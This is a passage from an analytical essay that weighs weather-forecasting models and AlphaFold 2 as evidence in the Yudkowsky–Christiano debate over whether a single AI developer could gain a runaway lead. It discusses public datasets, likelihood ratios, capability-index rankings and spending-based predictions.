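The objection is much stronger for claims about a decisive advantage. Even a perfect weather forecast would give its owner an advantage in only a few kinds of decision. A general AI could be useful in research, business and war at the same time. A lead in one area might therefore help its owner gain a lead in others, but weather models offer no way to test this.

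### How much depended on one public dataset?

Without ERA5, few new teams could have competed, and similar free access may not exist in a field where one company owns the best data. But as the protein case shows, public data let several teams compete without ensuring that they succeed at the same time.

This objection also partly supports Hanson, who expected developers to depend on what others had built. But he had in mind a market of specialised companies, and the most important supplier in weather was a publicly funded institution that charged nothing. The case supports his claim that progress is shared, but it doesn't show that companies in a market would share it.

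### Choosing the example

People will probably conclude that rivals stay close if they generalize from weather models, and the opposite if they generalize from AlphaFold 2. The same problem arose in the 2021 discussions, where Yudkowsky and Christiano each thought the other's examples were unusual. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2, the atomic bomb and the Wright brothers' aeroplane. Christiano cited translation, self-driving cars and image recognition, where he saw a long series of small gains.

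Two examples are weak evidence about how often one project gains a runaway lead. Suppose one person expects a runaway leader in half of all fields, and another expects one in a tenth. Weather had no runaway leader, an outcome with a probability of 0.5 on the first view and 0.9 on the second, so it favours the second by a factor of 1.8. AlphaFold 2's lead favours the first by a factor of 0.5/0.1, or 5. Together, the two cases favour the first view by a factor of 5/1.8, or about 2.8.

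These probabilities are invented, but a runaway leader is still stronger evidence than close competition. Close competition is common on either view, so one more example changes little, whereas a runaway leader would surprise anyone who thinks they are rare. But people discuss AlphaFold 2 because its lead was so large, so it isn't a random draw from all fields. The calculation would be meaningful only for a sample of fields chosen without knowing who led them.

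### Evidence from general-purpose AI

The most relevant competition is between developers of general-purpose AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into its Capabilities Index. In its figures up to September 2026, including those in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an OpenAI model ranked first on four dates: GPT-4 in March 2023, o1 in December 2024, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Another company may have led between those dates.

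The index differs from a weather score because it covers many tasks and measures models that developers can use to help build the next ones. Cotra noted in 2021 that programmers were already starting to use OpenAI's Codex for routine coding. A lead in these models could therefore compound, unlike a lead in weather models. But a company can rank first for years without ever being far ahead, because the ranking doesn't measure how many months behind the next developer is.

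Yudkowsky also suggested a test based on spending. If more than 50 billion dollars went into a single project to build human-level AI, he said, an observer should start to lean slightly towards Christiano's picture of a crowded industry. Spending of 10 trillion dollars would favour that picture by perhaps 20 to 1. Unlike the grades for weather, this prediction came before the outcome was known.
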